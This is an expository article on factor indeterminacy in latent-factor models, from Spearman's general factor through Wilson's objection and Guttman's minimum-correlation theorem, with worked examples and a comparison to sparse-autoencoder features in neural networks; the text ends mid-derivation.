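# Factor indeterminacy: why latent-factor models do not fix their factors, and whether learned neural-network features can be read as real

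## Factor models, common causes and neural-network features

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured quantities by a few unmeasured ones, called factors. It goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that scores on quite different mental tests all correlated positively and attributed this to a single general ability. Researchers have since applied the method to ocean regions, tissue samples and much else. Factor indeterminacy means that even if we knew every number in the model exactly, infinitely many different variables would qualify as the factor. Specialists in psychological measurement have argued about this, on and off, for nearly a century. The argument now also matters to researchers who study neural networks. They break the networks' internal states down into "features", using methods that resemble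 factor analysis in several respects, and want to know whether those features are real.

### A test with four items

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works with a deliberately small example. A great many pupils take a test with four items, x₁ to x₄. Rescale the scores so that each item has mean 0 and variance 1. Pupils who do well on one item tend to do well on the others, and the six correlations are .48 (items 1 and 2), .40 (1 and 3), .32 (1 and 4), .30 (2 and 3), .24 (2 and 4) and .20 (3 and 4). Johnson supposes that one unobserved variable f, also with variance 1, accounts for all of them:

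x₁ = .8f + e₁,  x₂ = .6f + e₂,  x₃ = .5f + e₃,  x₄ = .4f + e₄.

Here f is the common factor. The fixed numbers .8, .6, .5 and .4 are the loadings, which measure how strongly each item depends on f. The e's are the unique factors, one per item. Each covers whatever the common factor does not account for in that item, such as a lucky guess or a skill that only this item needs. A pupil's factor score is the value of f for that pupil. Meg, one of Johnson's imaginary pupils, has raw marks of 94, 89, 91 and 90. The tester can observe these marks but not her factor score, which is often what the tester wanted to know.

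The correlation between any two items is the product of their loadings, so the six correlations are .8 × .6 = .48, .8 × .5 = .40, and so on. If the items all involve mentally rotating objects, a researcher might read f as the ability to do that, and the loadings would then show how much each item draws on that ability.

With p observed variables and m common factors, the same model is

x = Λf + e,

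where x and e are columns of p variables, f is a column of m variables and Λ is a p × m table of loadings. All variables have mean zero. Two assumptions do most of the work:

- the common factors are uncorrelated with the unique factors, E[fe′] = 0;
- the unique factors are uncorrelated with one another and each has positive variance, so that E[ee′] = Ψ is a table with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

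(E stands for the average over the population, and the prime turns a column into a row.) Write Φ = E[ff′] for the covariances of the common factors among themselves. The covariances of the observed variables then follow by multiplying out:

Σ = E[xx′] = E[(Λf + e)(Λf + e)′] = ΛE[ff′]Λ′ + ΛE[fe′] + E[ef′]Λ′ + E[ee′] = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ.

The first assumption makes the two middle terms zero. The second makes Ψ diagonal, so Ψ adds only to the variances, and every correlation between two different items must come from ΛΦΛ′. In the four-item example, the diagonal entries of Ψ are .36, .64, .75 and .84, each equal to the item's variance of 1 minus its squared loading.

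### Common causes and screening off

One reason to make these two assumptions rather than others comes from the common-cause principle of Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science whose book *The Direction of Time* appeared posthumously in 1956. According to this principle, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause, and they are independent once that cause is held fixed.

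The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), by Christopher Hitchcock and Miklós Rédei, gives a numerical version of one of Reichenbach's own examples. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurant. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each falls ill with probability .8; on other nights each falls ill with probability .1. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. On nights with tainted food, both are ill 64% of the time, which is .8 × .8, so learning that one actor is ill does not change the probability that the other is. The same holds on nights with good food. The state of the food *screens off* one illness from the other, which means that holding the common cause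 fixed makes the correlated effects independent, or at least uncorrelated.

When the cause can take many values, the usual reading of Reichenbach requires independence at each of them. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds that Reichenbach's text shifts between this reading and a weaker one that requires independence only at particular values.

In the factor model, screening off is spread over the two assumptions above. For two items and a single factor with variance 1, and before assuming anything about the e's,

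Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ + λᵢCov(f, eⱼ) + λⱼCov(f, eᵢ) + Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ).

Setting the correlations between f and the unique factors to zero removes the second and third terms. Setting the correlations among the unique factors to zero removes the fourth. If either assumption fails, the factor may not account for all of the correlation between the items. Johnson takes the two assumptions together as the formal statement of Reichenbach's principle for this model. Subtracting λᵢf from each item leaves only the e's, which are uncorrelated, so the factor screens off the correlations between the items. Full independence requires a further assumption, such as normally distributed variables.

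This algebra does not make f a cause. Some psychometricians read the same equations as only a summary of the correlations. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, argue against that reading when the aim is to measure something like intelligence. If the factor *is* the variance that the items share, it cannot also produce that variance, since nothing causes itself. They concede that scores gathered at one time cannot settle the matter, because other causal structures can always produce the same correlations, and that nobody can directly set a pupil's intelligence and see how the answers change. So their argument establishes what testers are committed to when they use the model as a measuring instrument, but not whether the common cause exists.

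### Three things that can be uncertain

People who say that a factor model is "not unique" may mean quite different things, and it pays to pull them apart early.

They may mean that nobody knows how many factors there are or what the loadings are. This is largely an estimation problem, and more data helps. Johnson simulated 3,000 pupils from the four-item model and recovered loadings of .79, .59, .52 and .41, close to the true values.

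They may instead mean that the axes are arbitrary. Suppose there are two uncorrelated factors, each with variance 1, and let H be any rotation, a table of numbers for which HH′ is the identity. Then

Λf = (ΛH)(H′f).

The new loadings ΛH and the new factors H′f give exactly the same x as the old ones, with the same unique factors and the same correlations. Take six tests, three verbal and three spatial, and the rotation H with rows (.8, −.6) and (.6, .8):

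| Test | Loading on f₁ | Loading on f₂ | Loading on .8f₁ + .6f₂ | Loading on −.6f₁ + .8f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .80 | 0 | .64 | −.48 |
| Reading | .60 | 0 | .48 | −.36 |
| Spelling | .50 | 0 | .40 | −.30 |
| Mental rotation | 0 | .70 | .42 | .56 |
| Map reading | 0 | .50 | .30 | .40 |
| Paper folding | 0 | .40 | .24 | .32 |

The left-hand loadings suggest a verbal ability and a separate spatial one. On the right, every test loads positively on the first factor, which looks like a general ability, while the second factor contrasts spatial skill with verbal skill. Both sides of the table give the same correlations between tests, so no amount of test scores could favour one over the other. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and reading is .80 × .60 = .48 on the left and .64 × .48 + .48 × .36 = .48 on the right.

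This freedom is called rotation indeterminacy. Researchers remove it by adding conditions, such as fixing certain loadings at zero. These conditions may be sensible, but they come from the researcher. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, states that a model with m factors needs at least m² − m conditions if the factors may correlate, which is two for two factors and ninety for ten.

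Finally, people may mean that the factor itself remains undetermined after all of this is settled. In the four-item example, the number of factors and all the loadings are known, and because there is only one common factor, the only possible rotation is to flip the sign of f. Still, many different variables can take the place of f in the equations and satisfy every assumption, and they can give the same pupil different factor scores. This is factor indeterminacy, the main subject from here on. Testing more pupils does not reduce it, since it is present even when the whole population's item scores are known. Johnson, who complains that the literature often confuses factor indeterminacy with rotation, distinguishes them geometrically. A rotation picks new axes within one fixed space of factors, whereas factor indeterminacy leaves open which space it is.

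### Activations, features and dictionaries

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and has one activation per token at each layer. Researchers can treat these numbers like test scores in psychology, with inputs in place of pupils and coordinates of the activation in place of test items. They can read every number, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

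Interpreting the coordinates one at a time is difficult when a single coordinate responds to unrelated things. In the layers that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposes, each coordinate is the output of one artificial neuron. The paper describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis for large language models and notes that a neuron can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

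If the hypothesis is right, the things to look for are directions in the space of activations. A feature, in the sense used here, is such a direction together with the amount of it present for each input. (Barez and colleagues ask for more: their features must also correspond to a concept and affect the network's behaviour.) A dictionary is the full set of directions that a method learns. Bricken and colleagues write each activation x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ plus a constant,

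x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

in which only a few of the amounts zᵢ differ from zero for any one input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder computes the amounts from the activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the amounts:

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e),

x̂ = W_d z + b.

W_e and W_d are tables of learned weights, b and b_e are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The columns of W_d are the feature directions. Training adjusts all of these to make

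‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ|zᵢ|

small on average. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero; α sets the balance between the two. One would rather penalise the number of active features directly, but that count is flat almost everywhere and so gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every amount, lengthen every direction to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser. In the variant that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe as currently the most popular, the encoder simply keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

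Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

The SAE's reconstruction, x̂ = W_d z + b, has a similar form to the factor model, x = Λf + e. Feature directions correspond to the columns of loadings, feature amounts to factor scores, and the reconstruction error roughly to e. Peeters makes the connection from the other side and treats the factor model as a linear autoencoder. However, a factor analyst wants far fewer factors than observed variables, while an SAE usually has far more features than the activation has coordinates and relies on sparsity to make that workable. The SAE's training objective also does not require the reconstruction errors to be uncorrelated with one another, whereas the factor model requires this of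 its unique factors.

Some of the freedom in choosing a dictionary is harmless, such as listing the features in another order or measuring a feature's amount in different units. A more serious problem arises when two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

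A feature returned by a method of this kind may be something the network contains, or it may be one of many equally good descriptions of the same activations. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not take a side, although the appearance of similar features in different models inclined them towards the first answer. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and to avoid calling them the true ones. The question is similar to whether general intelligence causes test scores or summarises them, except that an experimenter can change a network's activations and observe the effects.

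## 1904 to 1939: Spearman's general factor turns out not to be unique

### Spearman's test for a single factor

The positive correlations between mental tests show little by themselves, because many arrangements of causes would produce them. Spearman also noticed something more specific, which was that the correlations tended to keep the same proportions from one column of the table to the next. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, expressed this as an equation that should hold for any four tests. If r₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on, then

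r₁₃ × r₂₄ − r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.

He called the left-hand side the tetrad difference. A single common factor makes it zero, because each correlation is then the product of two loadings and both terms equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. In Johnson's four-item test, .40 × .24, .32 × .30 and the remaining pairing, .48 × .20, all equal .096. Suppose items 1 and 2 also shared a skill that the other two did not need, and this raised their correlation from .48 to .58. The last product would rise to .116 and no longer match the others. Spearman found that crossing out every *a* on a page and crossing out every *e* overlapped far too much to fit the equation. So did marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation, partly because some of the children had studied Latin for longer.

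In data from real pupils, sampling error keeps the differences from being exactly zero, so Spearman asked whether they were about as large as chance would produce. For five tests that 757 children had taken, he calculated a "probable error" of .011, meaning that about half of all chance deviations would be larger. Two of the differences he calculated were .001 and .032 in size.

If the equation holds, the loadings follow from the correlations. For item 1, λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = .48 × .40 / .30 = .64, so λ₁ = .8. Spearman also argued that whenever the equation holds throughout a table, each score can be split into a general part and a specific part, xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ. The general factor f is his *g*, and its weight differs between abilities. In 1904 he had estimated the ratio of *g*'s influence to that of the specific factor at 15 to 1 for talent in classics and 1 to 4 for talent in music.

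Spearman was careful about what *g* might be, and defined it by where it was to be found, as whatever the correlated tests had in common. He compared this to betting on a card by pointing at its back without having seen its face. His preferred guess was that *g* was a kind of mental energy, but he had no doubt that it was a definite quantity, with one value per person that stayed the same from test to test. Testers could estimate that value and say how wrong they were likely to be. From a single test with loading λ, the best estimate is λx, and its typical error is √(1 − λ²) times the error of a pure guess. For a loading of .5, that is 87%. This led Spearman to ask of the testing of his day, "Can testing of this sort be taken seriously?" The error of an estimate presupposes a true value. Spearman thought there was one, since he credited his colleague J. C. M. Garnett with a proof that the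 division into general and specific factors "can be effected in one way only".

### Thomson's dice and bonds

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, doubted that such tables pointed to a single factor. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, built ten imaginary tests out of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, and the resulting correlations met the criterion that Spearman then used to detect a general factor. Thomson had chosen the overlaps between tests carefully, but in his later "bonds" model they arise by chance. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small elements, or bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If item 1 uses 64% of the bonds and item 2 uses 36%, they share about 2,304, and their correlation is 2,304 / √(6,400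 × 3,600) = .48. If the other two items use 25% and 16%, the model reproduces all six of Johnson's correlations, although this mind contains no single general ability. Tredoux (2025), who sides with Spearman, objects that a bond able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so the model assumes the very thing it was meant to do without. Thomson himself had warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability was a fiction, because he claimed that the correlations could not settle whether it existed.

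This dispute is about whether one common cause or thousands of small ones produce the scores. Evidence from outside the tests, perhaps about the brain, might settle it. Factor indeterminacy would remain even if the dispute were settled entirely in Spearman's favour.

### Wilson's objection

The American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson tried to explain the problem to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. He then published it in a 1928 review of *The Abilities of Man*, pointing out that several different variables could serve as *g*.

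Each pupil's scores on the four-item test give four equations, one per item, but there are five unknowns: f, e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄. A pupil who scores exactly one standard deviation above average on every item has all four x's equal to 1. Setting f = 0 and every e to 1 reproduces these scores exactly, and so does setting f = 1 and the e's to .2, .4, .5 and .6.

The model's other conditions rule out many choices of f and the e's, but they do not remove this freedom. Across all the pupils, f and the e's must have the right averages and variances and be uncorrelated with one another. For five unobserved variables, that adds at most twenty conditions (five averages, five variances and ten correlations), however many pupils there are. With 10,000 pupils there are 50,000 unknowns and at most 40,020 conditions. Doubling the number of pupils roughly doubles the shortfall.

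A formula in Spearman's own appendix shows the same thing. To show that *g* exists for a limited number of tests, he wrote it as a weighted sum of the test scores plus a multiple of a further variable *i*. Apart from setting its scale, he required only that *i* be "uncorrelated with all the others". A different *i* gives a different *g*, yet two pages later he states that the division is unique.

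### Splitting the factor into two parts

In the early 1930s the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio made the objection more precise. According to Peeters, Piaggio divided *g* into a determinate part, which the test scores fix, and an indeterminate part, which they don't. He then showed how to construct different versions of *g* by varying the indeterminate part. For one factor, the division can be derived in a few lines.

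Let f be any variable that satisfies the model, and look for the weights b₁, b₂, … that make

f̂ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

the best linear prediction of f. The weights are best when the leftover part, u = f − f̂, is uncorrelated with every test, since any remaining correlation could be used to improve the prediction. The correlation between xᵢ and f is λᵢ, so this requires

λᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f̂) = λᵢ(b₁λ₁ + … + bₚλₚ) + bᵢ(1 − λᵢ²).

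The right-hand side uses the fact that two different tests correlate λᵢλⱼ, while each test has variance 1. The sum in brackets is the covariance of f̂ with f. It is also the variance of f̂, because u is uncorrelated with f̂, and since f has variance 1 it is the share of f's variance that the tests predict. Call it R², the determinacy of the factor. Rearranging gives

bᵢ = (1 − R²) λᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²).

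Multiply both sides by λᵢ and add up over the tests. The left-hand side becomes R² again, so that R² = (1 − R²)S, where

S = Σ λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²).

It follows that

R² = S / (1 + S)  and  bᵢ = λᵢ / [(1 − λᵢ²)(1 + S)].

None of these quantities depends on which f we started from. Every variable that qualifies as the factor has the same f̂ and differs from the others only in u, whose variance must be 1 − R² = 1/(1 + S).

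The converse is what makes the factor indeterminate. Take *any* variable u that has mean 0 and variance 1/(1 + S) and is uncorrelated with every test. Set f = f̂ + u and eᵢ = xᵢ − λᵢf. Then f has variance R² + (1 − R²) = 1, and its covariance with xᵢ is λᵢ, all of which comes from f̂. The remaining conditions can be checked directly:

Cov(f, eᵢ) = λᵢ − λᵢ = 0,

Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ − λᵢλⱼ + λᵢλⱼ = 0.

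So this f is a perfectly good common factor, wherever u came from.

The predictable part f̂ is the regression estimate, which a tester can calculate for a pupil. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951), a textbook whose original preface dates from November 1938, has a chapter on estimating a person's factors this way. Thomson's motive was to improve the selection of children for scholarship places at secondary school, one of which he had won at thirteen. He described factors as "fictitious" tests, which a tester can only approximate by weighting real ones so that their unwanted parts tend to cancel.

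For Johnson's four items the calculation runs as follows:

| Item | Loading λ | λ² / (1 − λ²) | Regression weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .8 | 1.778 | .575 |
| 2 | .6 | .563 | .243 |
| 3 | .5 | .333 | .173 |
| 4 | .4 | .190 | .123 |
| Sum | | S ≈ 2.864 | |

Hence R² = 2.864 / 3.864 ≈ .741. The items fix about 74% of the factor's variance, and u supplies the other 26%. Item 1 contributes most of the 74%, since it alone would give R² = .64. The estimate's typical error is √.259 ≈ .51, about half that of a pure guess. By the standards of Spearman's complaint about 87%, this is a respectable test.

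### Two abilities behind the same scores

Johnson compares two choices of u for this example, one with a normal, symmetric distribution and one with a strong skew. A cruder pair makes the arithmetic easy to follow. For the symmetric version, toss a coin for each pupil and let u be +.509 for heads and −.509 for tails. For the skewed version, roll a ten-sided die for each pupil and let u be +1.526 if it lands on 1 and −.170 otherwise. Both have mean 0 and variance .259, and neither has anything to do with the test. For the pupil whose four scores all equal 1, the regression estimate is .575 + .243 + .173 + .123, or about 1.113, and the possibilities are these:

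| How u is chosen | u | f | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, heads | .509 | 1.622 | −.298 | .027 | .189 | .351 |
| Coin, tails | −.509 | .605 | .516 | .637 | .698 | .758 |
| Die, lands on 1 | 1.526 | 2.640 | −1.112 | −.584 | −.320 | −.056 |
| Die, any other face | −.170 | .944 | .245 | .434 | .528 | .622 |

In every row, .8f + e₁, .6f + e₂, .5f + e₃ and .4f + e₄ each equal 1, apart from rounding. The coin and die versions both give the six correlations exactly across the whole population.

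The coin and die versions imply different distributions of ability. If f̂ is normally distributed, then under the coin version roughly 50 pupils in 10,000 have an ability more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the same number fall that far below. Under the die version, about 140 are that far above and only about 30 that far below. Johnson interprets his own skewed example in the same way, as implying a small group of exceptionally able people with no equally large group at the other extreme. A researcher could not tell from the four items whether such a group exists.

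If the ability to rotate objects exists and fits the model, part of it cannot be determined from the scores, and the equations cannot distinguish that part from the coin toss, although nobody believes that a coin toss is part of the ability. Johnson also points out that exchanging one competing factor for another leaves the number of unobserved variables, their means and variances, every correlation and every loading unchanged. Moving from Spearman's model to Thomson's bonds model, a different theory of the mind, changes all of these. The coin and the die are different ways of filling in the same theory. In 1955 the psychologist Louis Guttman worked out how far apart two such factors can be.

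### Spearman's replies

Spearman continued to believe that *g* was unique, and published articles defending this in 1933 and 1934. One line of defence follows from the way he had always treated estimates. If each person has a true amount of *g*, then u is the error in measuring it, and a test that leaves 26% of the variance undetermined is an imprecise instrument like any other. This position is coherent, but it assumes that each person has a single true amount of *g*, which Wilson had questioned. A thermometer's reading can be checked against other evidence of the temperature, but Spearman had defined *g* only as what the tests have in common. Several variables meet that definition equally well, so the problem is not only that *g* is unobserved.

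The stronger defence was that adding tests reduces the indeterminacy. Spearman had written in 1927 that when many different tests are pooled, their specific factors more or less neutralise one another, so the total approaches a measure of *g* alone. In the mathematical version in his appendix, *g* is just the rescaled sum of the tests when their number is very large, and the arbitrary variable *i* is not needed. The formula for R² is consistent with this, since every further test with a nonzero loading increases S. Piaggio likewise found that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit.

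However, the new tests must all fit the same single factor, and an added test can easily bring in an overlap of its own, as the Latin marks did. Steiger later called the appeal to an endless supply of suitable tests circular in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*. For any battery a school could actually give, the variance of u stays above zero.

There is one exception, which occurs in the table of made-up correlations Spearman used to introduce the tetrad equation. The test of naming opposites correlates .80 with a completion test and .60 with a memory test, which correlate .48 with each other. Its squared loading is therefore .80 × .60 / .48 = 1. In that table the opposites score *is* *g*, up to a change of scale, so *g* is uniquely determined. A real test of this kind would have to be free of every specific influence, including measurement error, and there would be little need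 for the other tests to measure *g*.

Wilson kept publishing about factor analysis until 1939. But according to Steiger's *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (1979), the argument was somehow lost or forgotten while psychologists developed and popularised multiple factor analysis, which allows several common factors.

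## 1952 to 1955: Guttman's theorem and how far two valid factors can differ

Piaggio's construction covered a single common factor. In 1952 the mathematician H. Kestelman extended it to several uncorrelated common factors. According to Peeters, Guttman in 1955 allowed the common factors to correlate, as verbal and spatial ability probably do, and supplied a number that measures how indeterminate a factor is. The number lets us calculate how much two variables can differ when both qualify as the same factor.

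### The theorem and its proof

Suppose we know the loadings Λ, the factor covariances Φ and the unique variances Ψ, and that together they reproduce the covariances of the observed variables, Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ. Each common factor has variance 1. Every unique variance is positive, which guarantees that Σ has an inverse, Σ⁻¹. The regression estimates are then

f̂ = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x  and  ê = x − Λf̂,

where f̂ is now a column of m estimates, one per common factor. Multiplying out gives E[f̂f̂′] = ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹ΛΦ. In the form in which Johnson presents Guttman's theorem, f and e fit the model if and only if there is a column u of m variables with

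f = f̂ + u,  e = ê − Λu,

E[ux′] = 0,  E[uu′] = Φ − E[f̂f̂′].

So u must be uncorrelated with every observed variable and have exactly the variances and covariances that f̂ lacks, and any u that meets these conditions yields valid factors.

To prove that every valid factor has this form, start with some f and e that fit the model and define u = f − f̂. The common factors are uncorrelated with the unique factors, so E[fx′] = E[f(Λf + e)′] = ΦΛ′. Hence

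E[ux′] = E[fx′] − ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹E[xx′] = ΦΛ′ − ΦΛ′ = 0.

Since f̂ is a linear function of x, u is also uncorrelated with f̂. The covariances of f are therefore those of f̂ plus those of u, so E[uu′] = Φ − E[f̂f̂′]. Substituting f = f̂ + u into e = x − Λf gives e = x − Λf̂ − Λu = ê − Λu.

To prove the converse, take any u that meets the two conditions and set f = f̂ + u and e = ê − Λu. The u's cancel in Λf + e, leaving Λf̂ + ê = x. The covariances also come out right:

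E[ff′] = E[f̂f̂′] + E[uu′] = Φ,

E[fe′] = E[fx′] − E[ff′]Λ′ = ΦΛ′ − ΦΛ′ = 0,

E[ee′] = Σ − ΛΦΛ′ − ΛΦΛ′ + ΛΦΛ′ = Ψ.

The second line uses the fact that E[fx′] = E[f̂x′] = ΦΛ′, because u contributes nothing. This completes the proof.

The covariance table of u also equals (Φ⁻¹ + Λ′Ψ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹. With one factor, Φ is 1 and Λ′Ψ⁻¹Λ is the sum S from the previous derivation, so this reduces to 1/(1 + S). With several factors, every combination of them stays partly indeterminate as long as every unique variance is positive, because the table inside the bracket is then finite and its inverse leaves some variance in every direction.

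The earlier rotation example used three verbal and three spatial tests. With the original loadings and uncorrelated abilities, which is Kestelman's case, the six tests determine 73% of the variance of verbal ability and 60% of that of spatial ability. If the abilities correlate .5, these figures rise to 74% and 63%, because each set of tests now provides a little information about the other ability. The arbitrary parts of the two constructed abilities can also no longer be chosen independently. They must correlate about .20 for the abilities to correlate .5.

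Such a pair is easy to make. Toss two coins for each pupil, let s₁ and s₂ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and set

u₁ = .510s₁,  u₂ = .121s₁ + .596s₂.

These have the required variances and covariance, so f̂₁ + u₁ and f̂₂ + u₂ serve as the verbal and spatial factors. Steiger gives the general method for uncorrelated factors, and Peeters for correlated ones. The method takes any variables with mean 0 and variance 1 that are uncorrelated with the tests and with each other, and multiplies them by a table Q for which QQ′ is the required covariance table of u.

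### Existence, and why more pupils do not help

Guttman also proved that if some Λ, Φ and Ψ reproduce Σ, then at least one set of variables f and e fits the model. Together with the theorem above, this means that a model that fits perfectly has infinitely many sets of factors. The proof shows that these factors exist mathematically, but not that pupils have an ability that causes their scores.

The construction works only if some variation among the pupils remains after we remove everything that weighted sums of the test scores can reproduce. In a very small population there may not be enough. Suppose a school has only six pupils, whose scores on the four-item test have exactly the correlations given earlier. Here u is a list of six numbers that must average zero and be uncorrelated with each of the four lists of scores. These five conditions leave one direction free, and the required variance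 fixes the length, so only u and −u qualify and the school has exactly two valid factors. With five pupils there would be none, and with seven there are infinitely many. With 10,000 pupils, u can point in any of 9,995 independent directions.

Adding pupils therefore enlarges the choice, though it improves the estimate of the loadings. The loadings that Johnson recovered with 3,000 simulated pupils would give a determinacy of .735, against a true value of .741. More pupils would bring the estimate closer to .741 but would not bring the true value closer to 1, because Guttman's proof already takes Σ as exactly known.

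In a large population the raw material need not even come from outside the test. If the item scores are jointly normal, x₁² − 1 is uncorrelated with all four items, since very high and very low scores on item 1 raise it equally. Multiply it by .36 to give it the variance that u needs, and

f = f̂ + .36(x₁² − 1)

meets every condition stated so far. This factor is a fixed formula in the test scores, yet it is only one valid factor among infinitely many, and a rather silly one, since it adds the same amount to the ability of pupils who did very well and very badly on item 1. A researcher who also requires f to be normally distributed, or independent of the unique factors, can rule it out. That still leaves infinitely many choices of u that are normal and independent of the scores.

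### The minimum correlation

Take one common factor and two variables that both qualify as it, f = f̂ + u and f* = f̂ + v. They share f̂, which has variance R². Both arbitrary parts are uncorrelated with f̂ and have variance 1 − R². Since f and f* have variance 1, their correlation is simply their covariance,

Corr(f, f*) = R² + Cov(u, v).

How negative can Cov(u, v) be? The variance of u + v is 2(1 − R²) + 2Cov(u, v), and no variance is negative, so Cov(u, v) ≥ −(1 − R²). Therefore

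Corr(f, f*) ≥ R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1.

The lower limit is attainable. Guttman's theorem does not restrict the sign of u, so if f̂ + u is valid, f̂ − u is too, and Cov(u, −u) = −(1 − R²). With several common factors, changing the sign of every entry of u leaves all its covariances unchanged and gives every factor its minimum simultaneously. In the six-test battery with correlated abilities, the minimum is .48 for verbal ability and .26 for spatial ability.

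| Determinacy R² | Correlation of f with f̂ | Minimum correlation 2R² − 1 | Pairs of pupils that the two factors rank in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| .25 | .50 | −.50 | 67% |
| .50 | .71 | 0 | 50% |
| .741 | .86 | .48 | 34% |
| .90 | .95 | .80 | 20% |

The last column compares the two most different valid factors, assuming that f̂ and u are normally distributed. For the four-item test, whose determinacy is .741, these two factors would give opposite ability rankings for about a third of all pairs of pupils. Their correlation is .48, so each predicts only 23% of the other's variance.

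At R² = .50, two valid factors can be completely uncorrelated. Their shared part, f̂, contributes .50 to their covariance, and their arbitrary parts, which have opposite signs, contribute −.50. This can happen on a test with three items that each have a loading of .5. The items correlate .25 with one another, S = 3 × .25/.75 = 1, which gives R² = .50, and f̂ is the plain average of the three scores. Two valid factors can then be made by tossing a coin for each pupil. The first, f, is the pupil's average plus .71 for heads or minus .71 for tails, and the second, f*, is the average with those signs reversed. A pupil who averages .5 and tosses heads has f = 1.21 and f* = −.21. Across the population f and f* are uncorrelated, although each fully accounts for the correlations among the items.

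When R² is below .50, two versions of the ability can correlate negatively, so that pupils who are high on one tend to be low on the other. Johnson regards this as a real danger in research on intelligence, where many correlations lie between .3 and .6. If f and f̂ correlated in that range, the minimum correlation between two versions would be between −.82 and −.28. But correlations between single tests are a poor guide to the correlation between f and f̂, because f̂ combines the whole battery. No two items of the four-item test correlate above .48, yet f̂ correlates .86 with f. Negative correlations between versions are a danger mainly for short or weak batteries.

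### Valid factors as a cone

Peeters describes these results geometrically, representing each variable as an arrow from a common starting point. The arrow's length is the variable's standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between their variables, so the arrows of uncorrelated variables are at right angles.

All the weighted sums of the observed variables then lie in one flat space, and f̂ is an arrow of length R inside it. The arbitrary part u is at right angles to that space. Adding u to f̂ gives an arrow f of length 1 at an angle α to f̂, where cos α = R. Since u can point in any direction at right angles to the flat space, the valid factors form the surface of a cone around f̂.

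The two valid factors furthest apart lie on opposite sides of the cone, at an angle of 2α to each other. Their correlation, the minimum possible, is therefore cos 2α = 2cos²α − 1 = 2R² − 1. For R² = .50, each valid factor is at 45° to f̂, so opposite ones are at 90° and uncorrelated. For the four-item test, the widest angle is about 61°. Dividing the widest angle by 180° gives the share of reversed pairs in the table.

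No valid factor lies at the center of the cone. The arrow there, f̂, is too short to be one because its variance is R² rather than 1. Every arrow on the surface has an opposite across the cone, so, as Johnson remarks, no compromise factor stays moderately close to all the others. The cone narrows as determinacy rises and shrinks to f̂ only when R² reaches 1. If the researcher has not fixed the factor's sign, there is also a mirror-image cone pointing the other way.

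### What varies from one valid factor to another

As with the coin and the die, moving around the cone changes individual factor scores but leaves the fit, the loadings and all correlations within the model unchanged. Johnson suggests using Chebyshev's inequality to limit how far a score can lie from its regression estimate without knowing how u is distributed. By this inequality, at least 95% of any population lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean. In the four-item test u has a standard deviation of .51, so at least 95% of pupils have a factor score within about 2.3 of their regression estimate. If u were known to be normal, the margin would be 1.0. A margin of 2.3 either way is too wide to measure the ability usefully, since the ability itself has a standard deviation of 1.

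The correlation between a factor and anything outside the test varies as well, which matters even to researchers who never compute a factor score. Suppose that next year's exam mark y, rescaled to variance 1, correlates .24, .18, .15 and .12 with the four items. How strongly does the exam mark correlate with the ability? Split y into ŷ, the part that the items predict, and a leftover part w. Since u is uncorrelated with the items,

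Corr(f, y) = Cov(f̂, y) + Cov(u, w).

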